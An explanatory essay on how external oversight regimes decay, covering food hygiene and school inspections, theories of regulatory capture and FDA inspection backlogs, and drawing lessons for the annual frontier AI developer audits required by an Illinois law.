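# Why external oversight regimes decay over time and what that means for AI audits

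## What an oversight regime is and how it decays

An oversight regime is a standing arrangement in which an outside body checks an organisation against a standard. Examples include food hygiene inspections, school inspections and financial audits of companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates a new one by requiring the largest frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. No other US state had required this before, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

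Older regimes give some reason to doubt that those audits will find and fix as many problems in their tenth year as in their first. In those regimes, inspections fall behind schedule, trained inspectors leave, managers stop acting on findings, or inspections stay on schedule but find less. Decay here means a lasting fall in what a regime checks, detects or gets corrected while its legal mandate stays in place.

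### The parts of a regime

An oversight regime has six parts: a mandate, a standard, staff, access, funding and consequences. A council officer's visit to a restaurant kitchen in England depends on all six. Most of the rules for that visit are in the *Food Law Code of Practice (England)* (2025), which the Food Standards Agency writes for local councils.

The mandate is the council's statutory duty to enforce food law. Without it, the owner could turn the officer away, and the council could stop inspecting when money was short. The standard is hygiene law together with a scoring scheme, which also determines when the next visit is due. Without a shared standard, two officers could reach opposite verdicts on the same kitchen. The staff are officers who each need a recognised qualification, an assessment of competence and at least 20 hours of training a year, because an untrained officer can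 miss a serious hazard. Access means seeing the kitchen as it normally runs, so councils must generally inspect without notice.

Funding pays for the officer's time. *Local authority performance update* (Barnhouse, 2026), a paper for the Agency's board, reports that in April 2026 councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had allotted the equivalent of 1,729 full-time hygiene posts and filled 1,582 of them. Finally, the regime needs consequences, because without them an inspection only gives the owner advice. If the kitchen scores badly, an officer should return to check the particular faults, and the council can serve formal notices.

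### Four forms of decay

The simplest form of decay is a backlog, in which audits or inspections are due but not done. Staff loss is a fall in the number or skill of the people who can do the checking, and it includes unfilled posts. Sidelining means that the overseer still exists, but its access, authority or findings no longer affect decisions. Loss of detection means that audits happen on time but find a smaller share of the faults.

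Backlog and staff loss show up in ordinary administrative figures, but sidelining and loss of detection may not. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019), a Columbia Law Review article on inspectors at nineteen large US federal regulators, gives a legal reason why sidelining is easy there. The public mostly cannot observe decisions about monitoring, courts often cannot review them, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how federal agencies make rules and rulings, excludes them. A president or an agency head can therefore wind down inspection more easily than rulemaking or litigation.

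One form of decay tends to lead to another, most directly when staff losses cause backlogs. BBC News' *Delays in food hygiene inspections a 'serious public health issue'* reported that Scottish councils were short of around 47% of the inspection staff they needed.

A backlog of inspections can then make itself worse. If hygiene in a kitchen slips because nobody has visited, the eventual visit ends in enforcement, which takes the officer away from the next inspection. The Food Standards Agency's *Local authority performance update* on the first half of 2025/26 noted that rising enforcement was putting more pressure on council teams. Barnhouse reports that formal hygiene enforcement in 2025/26 reached its highest level in over ten years and that councils were diverting officers from routine inspections more often, though the evidence on diversion is anecdotal.

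It is less clear whether late visits make kitchens worse. In Food Safety News' *FSA voices concern about lack of local authority resources for food safety* (2025), the Agency reported 9.1% fewer hygiene staff than a decade earlier and 5.7% more businesses, but no matching decline in food safety. The share of establishments rated "generally satisfactory" or better has also stayed at 97% for five years. But a rating lasts until the next visit, so a kitchen last inspected in 2021 is still counted under its 2021 rating.

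Thin staffing can also lower detection without increasing the backlog. In the April 2026 returns, 47 English councils had taken no food samples, down from 65 a year earlier, and several blamed a lack of resources and conflicting priorities. An officer can inspect a kitchen on the due date and still miss contamination that only a laboratory would find. It seems plausible that sidelined inspectors, whose reports change nothing, have less reason to stay, but food inspection offers no evidence on that.

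### What does not count as decay

A regime can decay only if it once worked. In Northern Ireland, 80.6% of the food standards checks due, which deal with matters such as labelling and composition, were outstanding in April 2020, the earliest date in Barnhouse's figures. The series contains no earlier, better state from which the regime fell, and the later figures are lower, at 26.5% in April 2024 and 40.8% in April 2025. At the highest-risk sites, only 5.3% of checks were outstanding in 2020. Without older figures, we can't tell whether the regime had never worked for most sites, officers had long ago settled on checking the highest-risk sites and little else, or the regime had decayed before 2020.

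Open repeal differs from decay because someone makes the decision publicly and has to answer for it. From 2012 to 2020, the Department for Education exempted schools with the top grade, "outstanding", from routine inspection by Ofsted, the school inspectorate for England. Inspectors could still visit if a desk review of performance data, staffing data and complaints raised concerns. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that in 2021/22 inspectors gave full graded inspections to about 370 schools that had gone an average of more than 13 years without one. Only 17% kept the top grade, although repeated desk reviews had not selected these schools for inspection. Ofsted cautions that it first inspected the schools that had waited longest and that its inspection framework had changed in the meantime, so the 17% does not measure decline at a typical exempt school.

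Ministers had withdrawn the duty to inspect those schools, so this was not decay. But from outside it could pass for a working regime, because 1,400 schools kept the grade "outstanding" through all eight years only because nobody inspected them. Some ordinary decay may also have occurred. The National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* put spending on school inspection in 2017-18 at 52% less, in real terms, than in 1999-2000, and found that Ofsted had struggled to meet its inspection targets. Part of that saving presumably came from visits that ministers had chosen to abolish, but the missed targets did not result from that choice.

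An overseer with too few staff ought to visit the riskiest sites first, so a backlog of low-risk sites may reflect a sensible shift of effort. Under the COVID-19 recovery plan, the Agency did not expect councils to inspect every site in the two lowest of five hygiene risk bands, D and E, and it collected no figures on them. The plan ended in 2023 and the ordinary schedule applied again. By April 2024, 42.3% of the inspections due in band D and 73.6% of those in band E were outstanding, compared with 1.3% in band A, the highest-risk band.

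Up to 2023 this seems to have been a shift of effort, since the Agency had planned it and councils kept up with the most dangerous kitchens. The backlog that has persisted since the plan ended is harder to excuse. In April 2026 half the inspections due in band E were still outstanding, as were 30.9% across all bands, compared with 14.7% in April 2020. The trend is towards recovery, so it is unclear whether the decline will last. The comparison with 2020 is also unreliable, because the percentage more than doubled while the number of outstanding inspections rose by only a fifth, from 46,381 to 56,020. This implies that the total due fell from about 315,000 to about 181,000.

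### Four basic measures

Coverage is the share of due inspections that the overseer carries out in a period. The age of overdue work is the time since each missed inspection fell due. The detection rate is the share of faults at inspected sites that inspectors find. The correction rate is the share of those detected faults that the auditee, the organisation under inspection, fixes.

A hypothetical agency has 200 sites, each due one visit this year. Inspectors visit 150, so coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and the backlog is 50 sites. Of these, 30 are two months overdue, 15 are six months overdue, and 5, which inspectors also missed in earlier years, are 30 months overdue. The mean time overdue is (30×2 + 15×6 + 5×30)/50, or 6 months, and the median is 2 months. Neither figure shows that five sites have gone unvisited for years, so the agency should publish the oldest cases too.

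Calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many faults actually exist, which no agency knows. An agency can estimate the rate with a back-check, a second, independent check of a sample of the work. Suppose the inspectors recorded 60 serious faults at their 150 sites. A second team revisits 30 of those sites, picked at random, and finds 20 faults, of which the first team had recorded 12. The estimated detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, which implies about 100 faults across the 150 sites. If both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, the true rate is lower. If auditees fix 45 of the 60 recorded faults, the correction rate is 75%.

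If faults are as common at the unvisited sites as at the visited ones, the share of all faults that the regime gets fixed is 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.75, or about 34%. That product can fall while one of its terms improves. Here are two ways the second year might go:

| | First year | Second year, hurried visits | Second year, findings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 75% | 95% | 75% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% | 60% |
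| Correction rate | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Share of all faults fixed | 33.8% | 28.5% | 11.3% |

When inspectors hurry their visits, the backlog drops from 50 sites to 10, and anyone who looked only at coverage would think the agency was doing well. When findings are ignored, inspectors work as well as before, but the regime achieves only a third as much.

### Evaluation, audit and inspection

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people writing about AI often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and warned that the confusion feeds mismatched expectations.

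A model evaluation measures what a model does, such as whether it helps someone trying to build a weapon, while an audit examines the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. A compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and whether anyone acted on the results. A model can do well on every test while the company breaks its own rules, for example by running a riskier, untested version internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that model tests, however rigorous, cannot support every safety claim on their own. The Illinois duty requires a compliance audit by a private auditor whom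 the developer hires.

Government inspection rests on public power. Van Loo describes it as the authority to collect non-public information from firms regularly, without suspicion of wrongdoing. US environmental inspectors, for example, can enter private premises and take samples under a neutral general plan. A private auditor, by contrast, sees what a contract or statute requires the company to show. The categories overlap. English food officers use audits as one inspection method, and Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts.

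Due dates also suit AI systems less well than they suit kitchens, which change slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor could achieve full coverage by completing every scheduled review, yet have out-of-date conclusions for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and coverage would then have to count those reviews as due too.

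### Kinds of evidence

No regime for auditing frontier developers is old enough to have decayed, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Each kind of evidence has a gap that another must fill. Theories explain why an overseer might weaken but not how often it happens. Official records track late inspections and vacant posts over many years but contain little about the faults inspectors missed. Records can also be unusable. For 2025/26, the Food Standards Agency could not give its board any food standards results for England and Northern Ireland because almost all the detailed returns from councils failed automatic checks under a new reporting system.

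Inquiries can use documents and testimony to reconstruct how overseers were sidelined, but governments tend to order them after disasters, so cases where overseers were ignored and no disaster followed go unstudied. Statistical studies compare large numbers of inspections, but overworked inspectors may differ from rested ones in ways the data do not capture. Field experiments avoid that problem by assigning conditions at random, but they usually cover one place and last a few years at most, which is a short time for observing a slow decline. Early AI audits and evaluations are closest in subject to the Illinois case, but they have the shortest record of these sources.

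## Theories of why regulators weaken with age

Bernstein (1955) argued in *Regulating business by independent commission* that regulatory agencies age predictably, starting out energetic and becoming passive. He was writing about independent US federal commissions, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to regulate railways. He described the pattern more clearly than its cause, and later writers have proposed several causes that lead to different predictions.

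### Bernstein's life cycle

Bernstein divided the life of a commission into four stages. In the first, gestation, people who feel that an industry has harmed them campaign for regulation, often for years, until Congress passes a law. The law tends to be a compromise with vague goals. In the second, youth, the commission takes on the industry with energy, but its staff are inexperienced and its opponents are well organised. The campaigners, believing they have won, turn to other things.

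In maturity the commission settles into a routine. Its staff deal with the industry every day and rarely with the public, so they come to rely on precedent and worry about the industry's health. By old age it mainly protects the firms it regulates and its own position. Legislators see little reason to give it money, and its work piles up. The usual name for this is capture, meaning that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

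Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, state the theory in a testable form. In their version, an agency loses general political support as it ages, which leads to capture, and the agency becomes rigid. Older agencies should then be more rigid than younger ones. But comparing old and young agencies could mislead, because many US regulators date from two bursts of lawmaking, the Progressive Era and the New Deal. If those agencies are unusually rigid, the cause might be their age or the kind of law Congress wrote in those years. Following the same agencies over several decades would be a better test.

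In the doctoral thesis *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, Weingast (1978) objected that Bernstein had described a decline without giving a mechanism for it. Aging, which Bernstein invoked with phrases such as "vigorous youth" and "hardening of the arteries," explains why people weaken, but an agency can replace its staff. Weingast suspected that Bernstein's theory depended on fading public support. If so, Bernstein still needed to explain why support always fades and could not come back.

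### Weak from the start, or weaker later

A regulator that serves its industry may have done so from the beginning. In this rival theory, which Weingast called "cartel-by-design", producers who want to escape competition ask the government for a regulator to organise their market. Under both theories, an old agency favours its industry, so an observer who looks only at the agency's later years can't tell which theory is right.

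Researchers can easily misinterpret cases like the Interstate Commerce Commission. The economist George Stigler found that the commission protected existing carriers from the new trucking industry in the 1920s and 1930s, and he took this as evidence that regulation is designed to benefit the regulated industry. But the commission was by then more than thirty years old, so the finding fits Bernstein's theory equally well.

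Two other economists, Spann and Erickson, found that in the commission's first years charges for short rail journeys fell, charges for long ones rose, and the total benefit to society went down. They concluded that the general public could not have been behind the commission. Weingast replied that farmers in the Grange movement, perhaps allied with merchants, had campaigned for it, and that nobody had credited the general public. Cheaper short journeys may well have left the campaigners better off. On that reading, the commission served its founders at first, and its later protection of carriers was a real decline.

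Northern Ireland's food standards checks lack early records of this kind, so nobody can settle the question there.

### Public support

In Weingast's own theory, politicians make the agency serve a large group of voters while that group cares about an issue, because doing so wins votes. When those voters lose interest, only the industry still rewards politicians, so policy shifts towards it. Unlike Bernstein's cycle, this shift can reverse. The Federal Trade Commission returned to antitrust and consumer protection after years of shielding small businesses from competition. Environmental groups gained influence over nuclear power policy after it had benefited only the industry for two decades.

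Weingast used agency budgets to test the theories. He argued that serving an unorganised public costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so an agency's budget should show whom Congress wants it to serve. He applied this test to consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. His theory fitted best in every area except food and drugs, where none of the theories did well. Weingast described the results as preliminary, and budgets are an indirect measure because Congress may also raise them to cover new duties.

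If lost support causes decay, keeping some of that support might prevent it. Sabatier (1975), in *Social movements and regulatory agencies*, started from Bernstein's suggestion that decline begins when the constituency for regulation disappears. He used case studies to explore when an agency will try to build a supportive constituency, and when such a group can monitor the agency well enough to prevent its decline after the wider public has lost interest. On this account, decay depends on who still monitors the agency, so two agencies of the same age could fare quite differently. Case studies can show that a small organised group is sometimes enough, but they are weak evidence of how often.

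Sabatier's remedy also depends on such a group being able to see what the regulator does, and Van Loo points out that the public mostly cannot observe decisions about monitoring. A campaign group can read a new rule and object to it, but it may never learn that inspectors have stopped visiting a plant.

### How capture could grow over time

Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, built a formal model in which capture grows out of repeated dealings between a regulator and an interest group, such as the firm it regulates. The politicians above the regulator set the institutions that limit the group's influence. How regulation develops depends on what each of the three knows and how much each values the future.

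Repeated dealings matter because no court will enforce a corrupt bargain. If a regulator hides evidence in return for a later reward, the firm can withhold the reward. Each side must therefore rely on the other's wish to keep the arrangement going, and the difficulty of doing so makes the deal harder to make.

A much simpler model than Martimort's shows the logic. Each year the regulator can do the firm a favour worth *v*, and the firm promises a reward *r* afterwards. A firm that breaks its promise saves *r* but gets no more favours. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value that the firm puts today on a dollar it will receive next year. Keeping the promise pays if

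*r* ≤ δ(*v* − *r*)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to *r* ≤ δ*v*.

If the favour is worth $100, a patient firm with δ = 0.9 can credibly promise up to $90, but an impatient one with δ = 0.3 can promise only $30. A regulator who wants at least $50 for the risk will deal only with the patient firm. If the regulator also has a 50% chance each year of moving to another post, which would end the arrangement, the patient firm's effective δ drops to 0.45. It can then promise only $45, which is less than the regulator will accept.

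This explains why capture is possible, but not why it should increase. One reason is that the regulator may not know at first how reliably a firm keeps its promises. Suppose half of all firms always keep their promises and the other half keep them half the time. The chance that an unknown firm will keep its first promise is 75%. After one kept promise, the chance that it will keep the next is 83%, and after two it is 90%. A regulator who would risk a large favour only if she were at least 85% sure of the firm might therefore do small favours for two years and a large one in the third, even if nobody's character changed and the public was watching throughout.

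*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with a well-paid job later instead of a bribe. A bribe is secret, but hiring a former regulator publicly shows that the firm rewards leniency, which makes its promise to the next regulator more believable. De Chiara and Schwarz find that banning such jobs completely is usually less efficient than making them conditional on what the regulator reported.

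These models show that capture could grow with time, but not that it usually does. Moss and Carpenter, discussing later empirical research, wrote that compelling evidence no longer supports the older and more extreme accounts of capture. They think capture varies in degree, and that this variation is what needs explaining.

### Fear of criticism

An official can favour an industry without wanting anything from it. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. A commission should open a review to lower a utility's prices when its costs fall, and leave prices alone when costs are high. The utility knows its true costs, but the commissioner has only an estimate.

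In Leaver's model, the commissioner wants to do a good job but also cares about her reputation with colleagues and future employers. The utility complains publicly if she opens a review by mistake and stays silent if she is wrongly generous. Suppose high and low costs are equally likely and one commissioner's estimates are right 90% of the time. If her estimate suggests low costs and she opens a review, she has a 10% chance of public embarrassment. For a colleague whose estimates are right 60% of the time, the chance is 40%. Neither faces this risk if she does nothing, so less able commissioners sometimes hide their mistakes by doing nothing.

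Leaver used the length of commissioners' terms to test the reputation theory against a version of capture. If firms find it cheaper to bribe officials who stay longer, as they might in a repeated bargain, longer terms should mean fewer reviews when costs are falling. If officials fear for their reputations, longer terms should mean more reviews, because a commissioner with years left in the job worries less about future employers.

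The data were more consistent with fear of criticism. Longer terms never reduced the probability of a review, and in most models they raised it significantly more when costs were falling. Reviews were about 12 percentage points more likely under six-year terms than under five-year terms where operating costs were lowest, but no more likely where costs were highest. The average difference was about 6 points.

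An extra year was also associated with household electricity prices 0.0666 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver estimated the saving at around $20 per household a year, assuming that a household uses 105 million BTU of electricity, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. A typical US household uses roughly a third of that, so the saving is probably nearer $7.

The result counts against the idea that long tenure makes bribery easier. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the prospect of industry jobs leads to capture, because commissioners with longer terms also need such jobs less urgently. Leaver sets the jobs explanation aside, arguing that legislation has largely stopped commissioners from moving into the industry.

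The study also does not show that agencies get worse with age, since it compares terms of office. But fear of criticism could weaken an agency over time if its critics change. In a commission's early years, campaigners may attack lenient decisions as loudly as the industry attacks tough ones. Once the campaigners have gone, only tough decisions attract complaints, so a cautious official will make fewer tough decisions.

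### How politicians judge an agency

Politicians decide whether an overseer keeps its money and powers, but they have little information about how well it performs. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, point out that agencies seldom make the news, and that when they do, the news is usually bad. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how good it is, then learns from its "failures", when it bungles a task, and its "defections", when it acts against the politician's wishes. Both occur at random, at an average rate fixed for each agency (a Poisson process).

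The politician in effect keeps a running score,

*S*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) − λ*t*,

where *Z*(*t*) is the total loss from failures and defections after *t* years, and λ is the yearly loss expected from an average agency. She abolishes the agency when the score first reaches a fixed barrier. The barrier is higher than the cost of abolition, because abolition is practically irreversible and waiting brings more information.

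Each quiet year lowers the score by λ. If λ is 1 and the barrier is 6, a loss of 7 in the first year is enough to end an agency. After ten quiet years, it would take a loss of 16. This higher threshold is sensible if the agency's quality never changes, as the model assumes. But if the agency has decayed in the meantime, a politician who follows the rule will react slowly because she still gives it credit for its early years.

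The model implies that the risk of abolition starts at zero, rises to a peak as politicians learn, and then falls. The older view, which Carpenter and Lewis trace to the economist Anthony Downs, was that the risk is highest when an agency is created and declines afterward. They examined 398 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 227, or 57%, had ended by the end of 1997. In the raw data the risk peaked about five years after creation, but in their main statistical models the peak fell anywhere from 5 to 12 years, and their conclusion gives 12 as the best estimate. The evidence for an initial rise is fairly weak, because in their most flexible model the difference between year one and year five is significant only at about the 10% level.

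Agencies are abolished more often than many people assume. Using an earlier version of the data, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reported that 62% of agencies created since 1946 had been terminated, although the count printed alongside, 251 of 426, is 59%. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but Lewis notes that Kaufman left out agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so his sample favoured durable ones. Lewis identifies political turnover as a main cause of termination, because agencies are at greater risk once opponents of their creation gain power.

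However, termination differs from decay. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears with all its functions, but also if it loses its name, its location and some of its functions while its staff carry on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining work. If inspectors keep visiting the same sites for a renamed agency, little or no oversight is lost.

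Conversely, an agency can keep its name, mandate and offices while it inspects less and finds less, and it would still count as a survivor in both datasets. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that politicians can make an agency ineffectual by cutting its budget, but they leave such cases out, partly because they consider them rare, though they didn't measure how rare. Their figures are therefore useful for studying how politicians react to agencies, but they provide very little evidence of how often oversight decays.

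### What ten quiet years reveal

Rare disasters pose a particular problem for safety regulators, because their successes are disasters that did not happen. Suppose an industry without effective oversight would average 0.10 disasters a year, or one a decade, and a working regime cuts this to 0.02, or one every fifty years. If disasters occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The probability of ten years without a disaster is then 0.37 without effective oversight and 0.82 with it.

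In another industry the rate was always 0.02 and the inspectors achieve nothing. The probability of ten quiet years there is also 0.82. An observer who begins by thinking the following three situations equally likely, and then sees a quiet decade, should revise her beliefs like this:

| Situation | Disasters a year | Probability of ten quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
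| Serious danger, regime works | 0.02 | 0.82 | 33% | 41% |
| Danger always small, regime does nothing | 0.02 | 0.82 | 33% | 41% |
| Serious danger, regime does nothing | 0.10 | 0.37 | 33% | 18% |

The quiet decade makes the third situation less likely but leaves the first two equally likely, and another fifty quiet years would not change that. Yet whether the regime is worth paying for depends on which of the two is true. Abolishing it would raise the expected number of disasters per decade from 0.2 to 1 if the first is true, but would save money without causing more disasters if the second is. Even if a legislator abolishes a working regime, there is a 37% chance that the next ten years will be quiet, and her decision would then seem correct.

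Even ruling out the third situation takes a long time. The quiet would have to last about 37 years for the evidence to favour a rate of 0.02 over 0.10 by 20 to 1.

Rare failures are easier to learn from when there are many similar cases to pool. Weingast gives the example of television sets in the United States in the 1970s, when around 100 of about 100 million exploded each year. No household could learn the risk from its own set, but several years of national data showed that some brands exploded more often than others. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so an audit regime will have to look at more frequent events, such as near misses and the faults its auditors find.

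### Staff turnover

A regime can also fall behind without being captured or losing funding. Suppose an agency has 100 posts and 1,000 audits due each year, and a trained auditor completes 10 a year. The agency could keep up if trained auditors held every post. But if 15 of them leave each year and each replacement needs two years of training, 30 posts are always held by trainees who can't yet complete audits. The other 70 auditors complete 700 audits, so 300 more fall overdue each year.

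This assumes that the agency fills every vacancy immediately, that trainees complete no audits and never leave, that training them takes none of the trained auditors' time, and that every missed audit remains due. Some of these assumptions favor the agency. If it took a year to fill each vacancy, another 15 posts would stand empty and 450 audits would fall overdue each year. But if trainees could do half an auditor's work, the annual shortfall would drop from 300 audits to 150.

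If the agency starts with 100 trained people and departures come at the beginning of each year, 85 are productive in the first year and 70 in each year after that. The backlog is 150 audits after one year, 450 after two and 1,350 after five. Someone who looked only at the budget or the number of filled posts would see no change over those five years.

Managers could remove the shortfall without hiring anyone by asking each trained auditor to do about 14 audits a year instead of 10. Each audit would then get about 30% less time, so the agency would probably clear its backlog but have a lower detection rate.

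### Predictions to check

In an ordinary regime, several of these causes operate at once. Over the first ten years, the public loses interest, officials and firms get to know each other, and the first trained staff leave, so a fall in enforcement by the tenth year would fit almost every theory here. The useful tests are cases where one cause changes while the others stay constant. Official records sometimes contain such cases by chance, and an experimenter can also create them.

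| Explanation | Prediction | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing (Bernstein) | Agencies weaken as they get older and do not recover | Follow enforcement at the same agencies for decades and look for revivals |
| Public support (Weingast; Sabatier) | Oversight weakens when organised supporters leave and recovers if they return | Compare budgets and enforcement before and after a watchdog group forms or closes |
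| Repeated dealings (Martimort) | Leniency can grow the longer the same official and firm deal with each other | Assign inspectors to sites at random for short or long periods, then back-check their work |
| Fear of criticism (Leaver) | Officials are lenient when only their tough mistakes become public | Publish missed faults as well as false alarms for a random half of inspectors |
| Learning from rare events (Carpenter and Lewis) | Politicians close agencies soon after visible failures | Compare the dates of closures with those of scandals and hearings |
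| Staff turnover | Backlogs grow after trained staff leave, even if the budget and number of posts are steady | Compare departures and training times with overdue audits in later years |

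## Backlogs and staff losses in official records

US drug inspection is a close real example of the staffing calculation in the previous section. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the US market, more than half of them abroad. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 investigators into its main pool and lost 105, while still carrying out far fewer inspections than before the pandemic.

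### Drug inspections before and after the pandemic

The FDA ranks factories by risk and inspects only as many each year as its investigators can manage, so the yearly total is a better guide to decay than the share of visits done on time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, collected the totals in *Drug Safety* (2024). US fiscal years end in September, so fiscal year 2019 was the last full one before the pandemic.

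| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections | Domestic inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

The FDA stopped all but the most urgent inspections in March 2020. It resumed normal domestic inspections in July 2021 and began to resume normal foreign inspections in March 2022. The pandemic explains the collapse in 2020 and 2021, but not why the FDA still did 36% fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019. FDA officials attributed that to a shortage of investigators.

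Part of the gap is harmless because the FDA accepts some inspection reports from European regulators in place of its own visits. It used almost 200 of these reports in 2023, up from about 100 in 2019, but that increase makes up only about a sixth of the 606 missing inspections.

The pause also left a backlog of factories that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected for five years. Inspecting them left less time for the factories that its risk model ranked as most dangerous. For fiscal year 2024 the FDA planned shorter inspections at some low-risk sites, and the share of routine inspections planned for riskier sites rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

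### Why the investigators left

GAO reports 25 vacant FDA investigator posts in November 2021 and 51 in June 2024. The number reached 73 in 2023, according to *GAO finds persistent challenges in FDA's ability*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The 2021 figure appears to exclude a specialist group for foreign inspections, which had ten vacancies, while the 2024 figure includes that group. Counting the group in both years, vacancies probably rose from 35 to 51.

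Vacancies in the main pool of about 230 posts rose from 20 to 37. GAO attributes the rise to departures, but hires matched departures, so the number of people in the pool can hardly have changed. New posts or changes in counting probably explain much of the rise. The pool mostly lost experience. New investigators need two to three years before they can inspect alone abroad, and in June 2024, 36% of the pool could not yet do so. About 63% of investigators had joined within the previous five years.

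Experienced investigators also completed fewer inspections because they were training the newcomers, a reduction that the staffing calculation left out. Officials told GAO that matching the past number of inspections would be an "enormous challenge" even with as many investigators as in past years.

Of the 105 who left the pool, 61% moved to other jobs inside the FDA, 29% left the agency and 10% retired. Officials named travel as the biggest cause. Investigators spend 25% to 75% of their time away, and one travelled for 41 hours to reach an inspection in China. Pay mattered too, but at least 42% of those who moved to other FDA centres took the same salary, which suggests that many wanted less travel.

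The FDA raised pay and improved training. It made no full plan to reduce travel and workload, because lighter schedules would immediately mean fewer inspections. GAO replied that the loss of experienced staff was already having that effect. Both are right, and the problem is hard to escape because an agency that is behind on inspections has the least room to lighten its inspectors' workload, so it loses more inspectors. GAO recommended a full plan for travel and workload in 2024, and the recommendation was still open after the FDA's reply in March 2026.

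The FDA as a whole grew throughout this period. GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (2026) puts the agency's staff at the equivalent of 9,818 full-time posts in 2008 and 19,744 in 2024. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of staff working on human drugs rose by 10%, from 6,381 to 7,034, while drug inspections fell by 36%.

The source of the FDA's funding may be one reason. Industry fees paid for most of the growth in drug staff. The law limits what the FDA can spend these fees on, and in return the agency promises to review new products by agreed deadlines. Managers have good reason to protect reviews before routine inspections, because a late review breaks a promise to a paying company and a late inspection may go unnoticed. GAO does not draw this conclusion itself.

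### After the 2025 staff cuts

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA, which it oversees, would lose about 3,500 staff, but said the cuts would not affect inspectors. In *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories*, Malis, Dailey and colleagues spoke to inspectors who disagreed. One said that the FDA had laid off nearly 70 people who arranged travel, budgets and translators, had brought back only about a third, and could no longer inspect as many sites. The department maintained that inspections had not suffered.

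The yearly figures partly support each side. In FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal year 2025, routine inspections and inspections prompted by suspected problems together rose from 972 to 1,248. But domestic inspections accounted for nearly all of the increase, rising from 432 to 702, while foreign ones rose from 540 to 546. This is roughly what one would expect if the agency still had its inspectors but had trouble sending them abroad. Only about six months of the fiscal year came after the layoffs, so the figures are limited evidence of their effect.

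These figures leave out the FDA's pre-approval drug inspections, which GAO's totals include. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 156 for 2025. Adding them gives about 1,400 inspections, roughly 16% below 2019. This is a rough estimate, partly because the FDA's list of sites now includes 1,704 medical gas plants, almost all in the United States, and some of the extra domestic inspections may have been at these plants.

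The FDA was still short of staff in late 2026. In November, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported more than 1,000 vacancies across the agency, and a lawyer who works with the industry expected no quick improvement. In August, the FDA (2026) had acknowledged that travel demands can limit the number of inspections and announced a new internal council to coordinate inspections.

Even if the number of inspections recovers, inspectors may not find as much as they used to. In 2025 the FDA found problems serious enough for official action at 21.6% of the US sites it inspected but only 8% of the Chinese ones. Chinese factories may be cleaner or just better prepared for inspections. The FDA has usually announced foreign inspections in advance and relied on the factory to provide a translator. In a pilot in India and China, it is comparing about 250 unannounced inspections with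 about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. The pilot should give a much better idea of how much factories hide when they are warned, but the FDA expects it to take several years.

### Food inspections and an impossible target

In a 2011 law, Congress required the FDA to inspect high-risk US food facilities at least every three years and others at least every five. The law's target for foreign inspections rose from 600 in 2011 to 19,200 a year from 2016. GAO's *Food Safety* (2025) found that the FDA had not met its domestic targets since fiscal year 2018 and had consistently missed the foreign target. From 2018 to 2023, the FDA averaged 8,353 domestic and 917 foreign inspections a year, according to GAO's summary.

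The foreign inspection target is of little use for measuring decay because the FDA never came close to meeting it. *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) reports that inspections peaked at about 1,700 in 2019, less than a tenth of the target. Bloomberg Law reported that the FDA calls its foreign targets "unrealistic and unachievable", but the agency has not proposed a better number, so nobody can tell how many foreign inspections are really overdue.

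The fall in the FDA's foreign food inspections since 2019 is clearer evidence. The agency made 1,140 in fiscal year 2025, 17% fewer than the year before and nearly 35% fewer than in 2019. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that this was the lowest level since 2011 outside the pandemic, and about two dozen current and former officials blamed the staff cuts.

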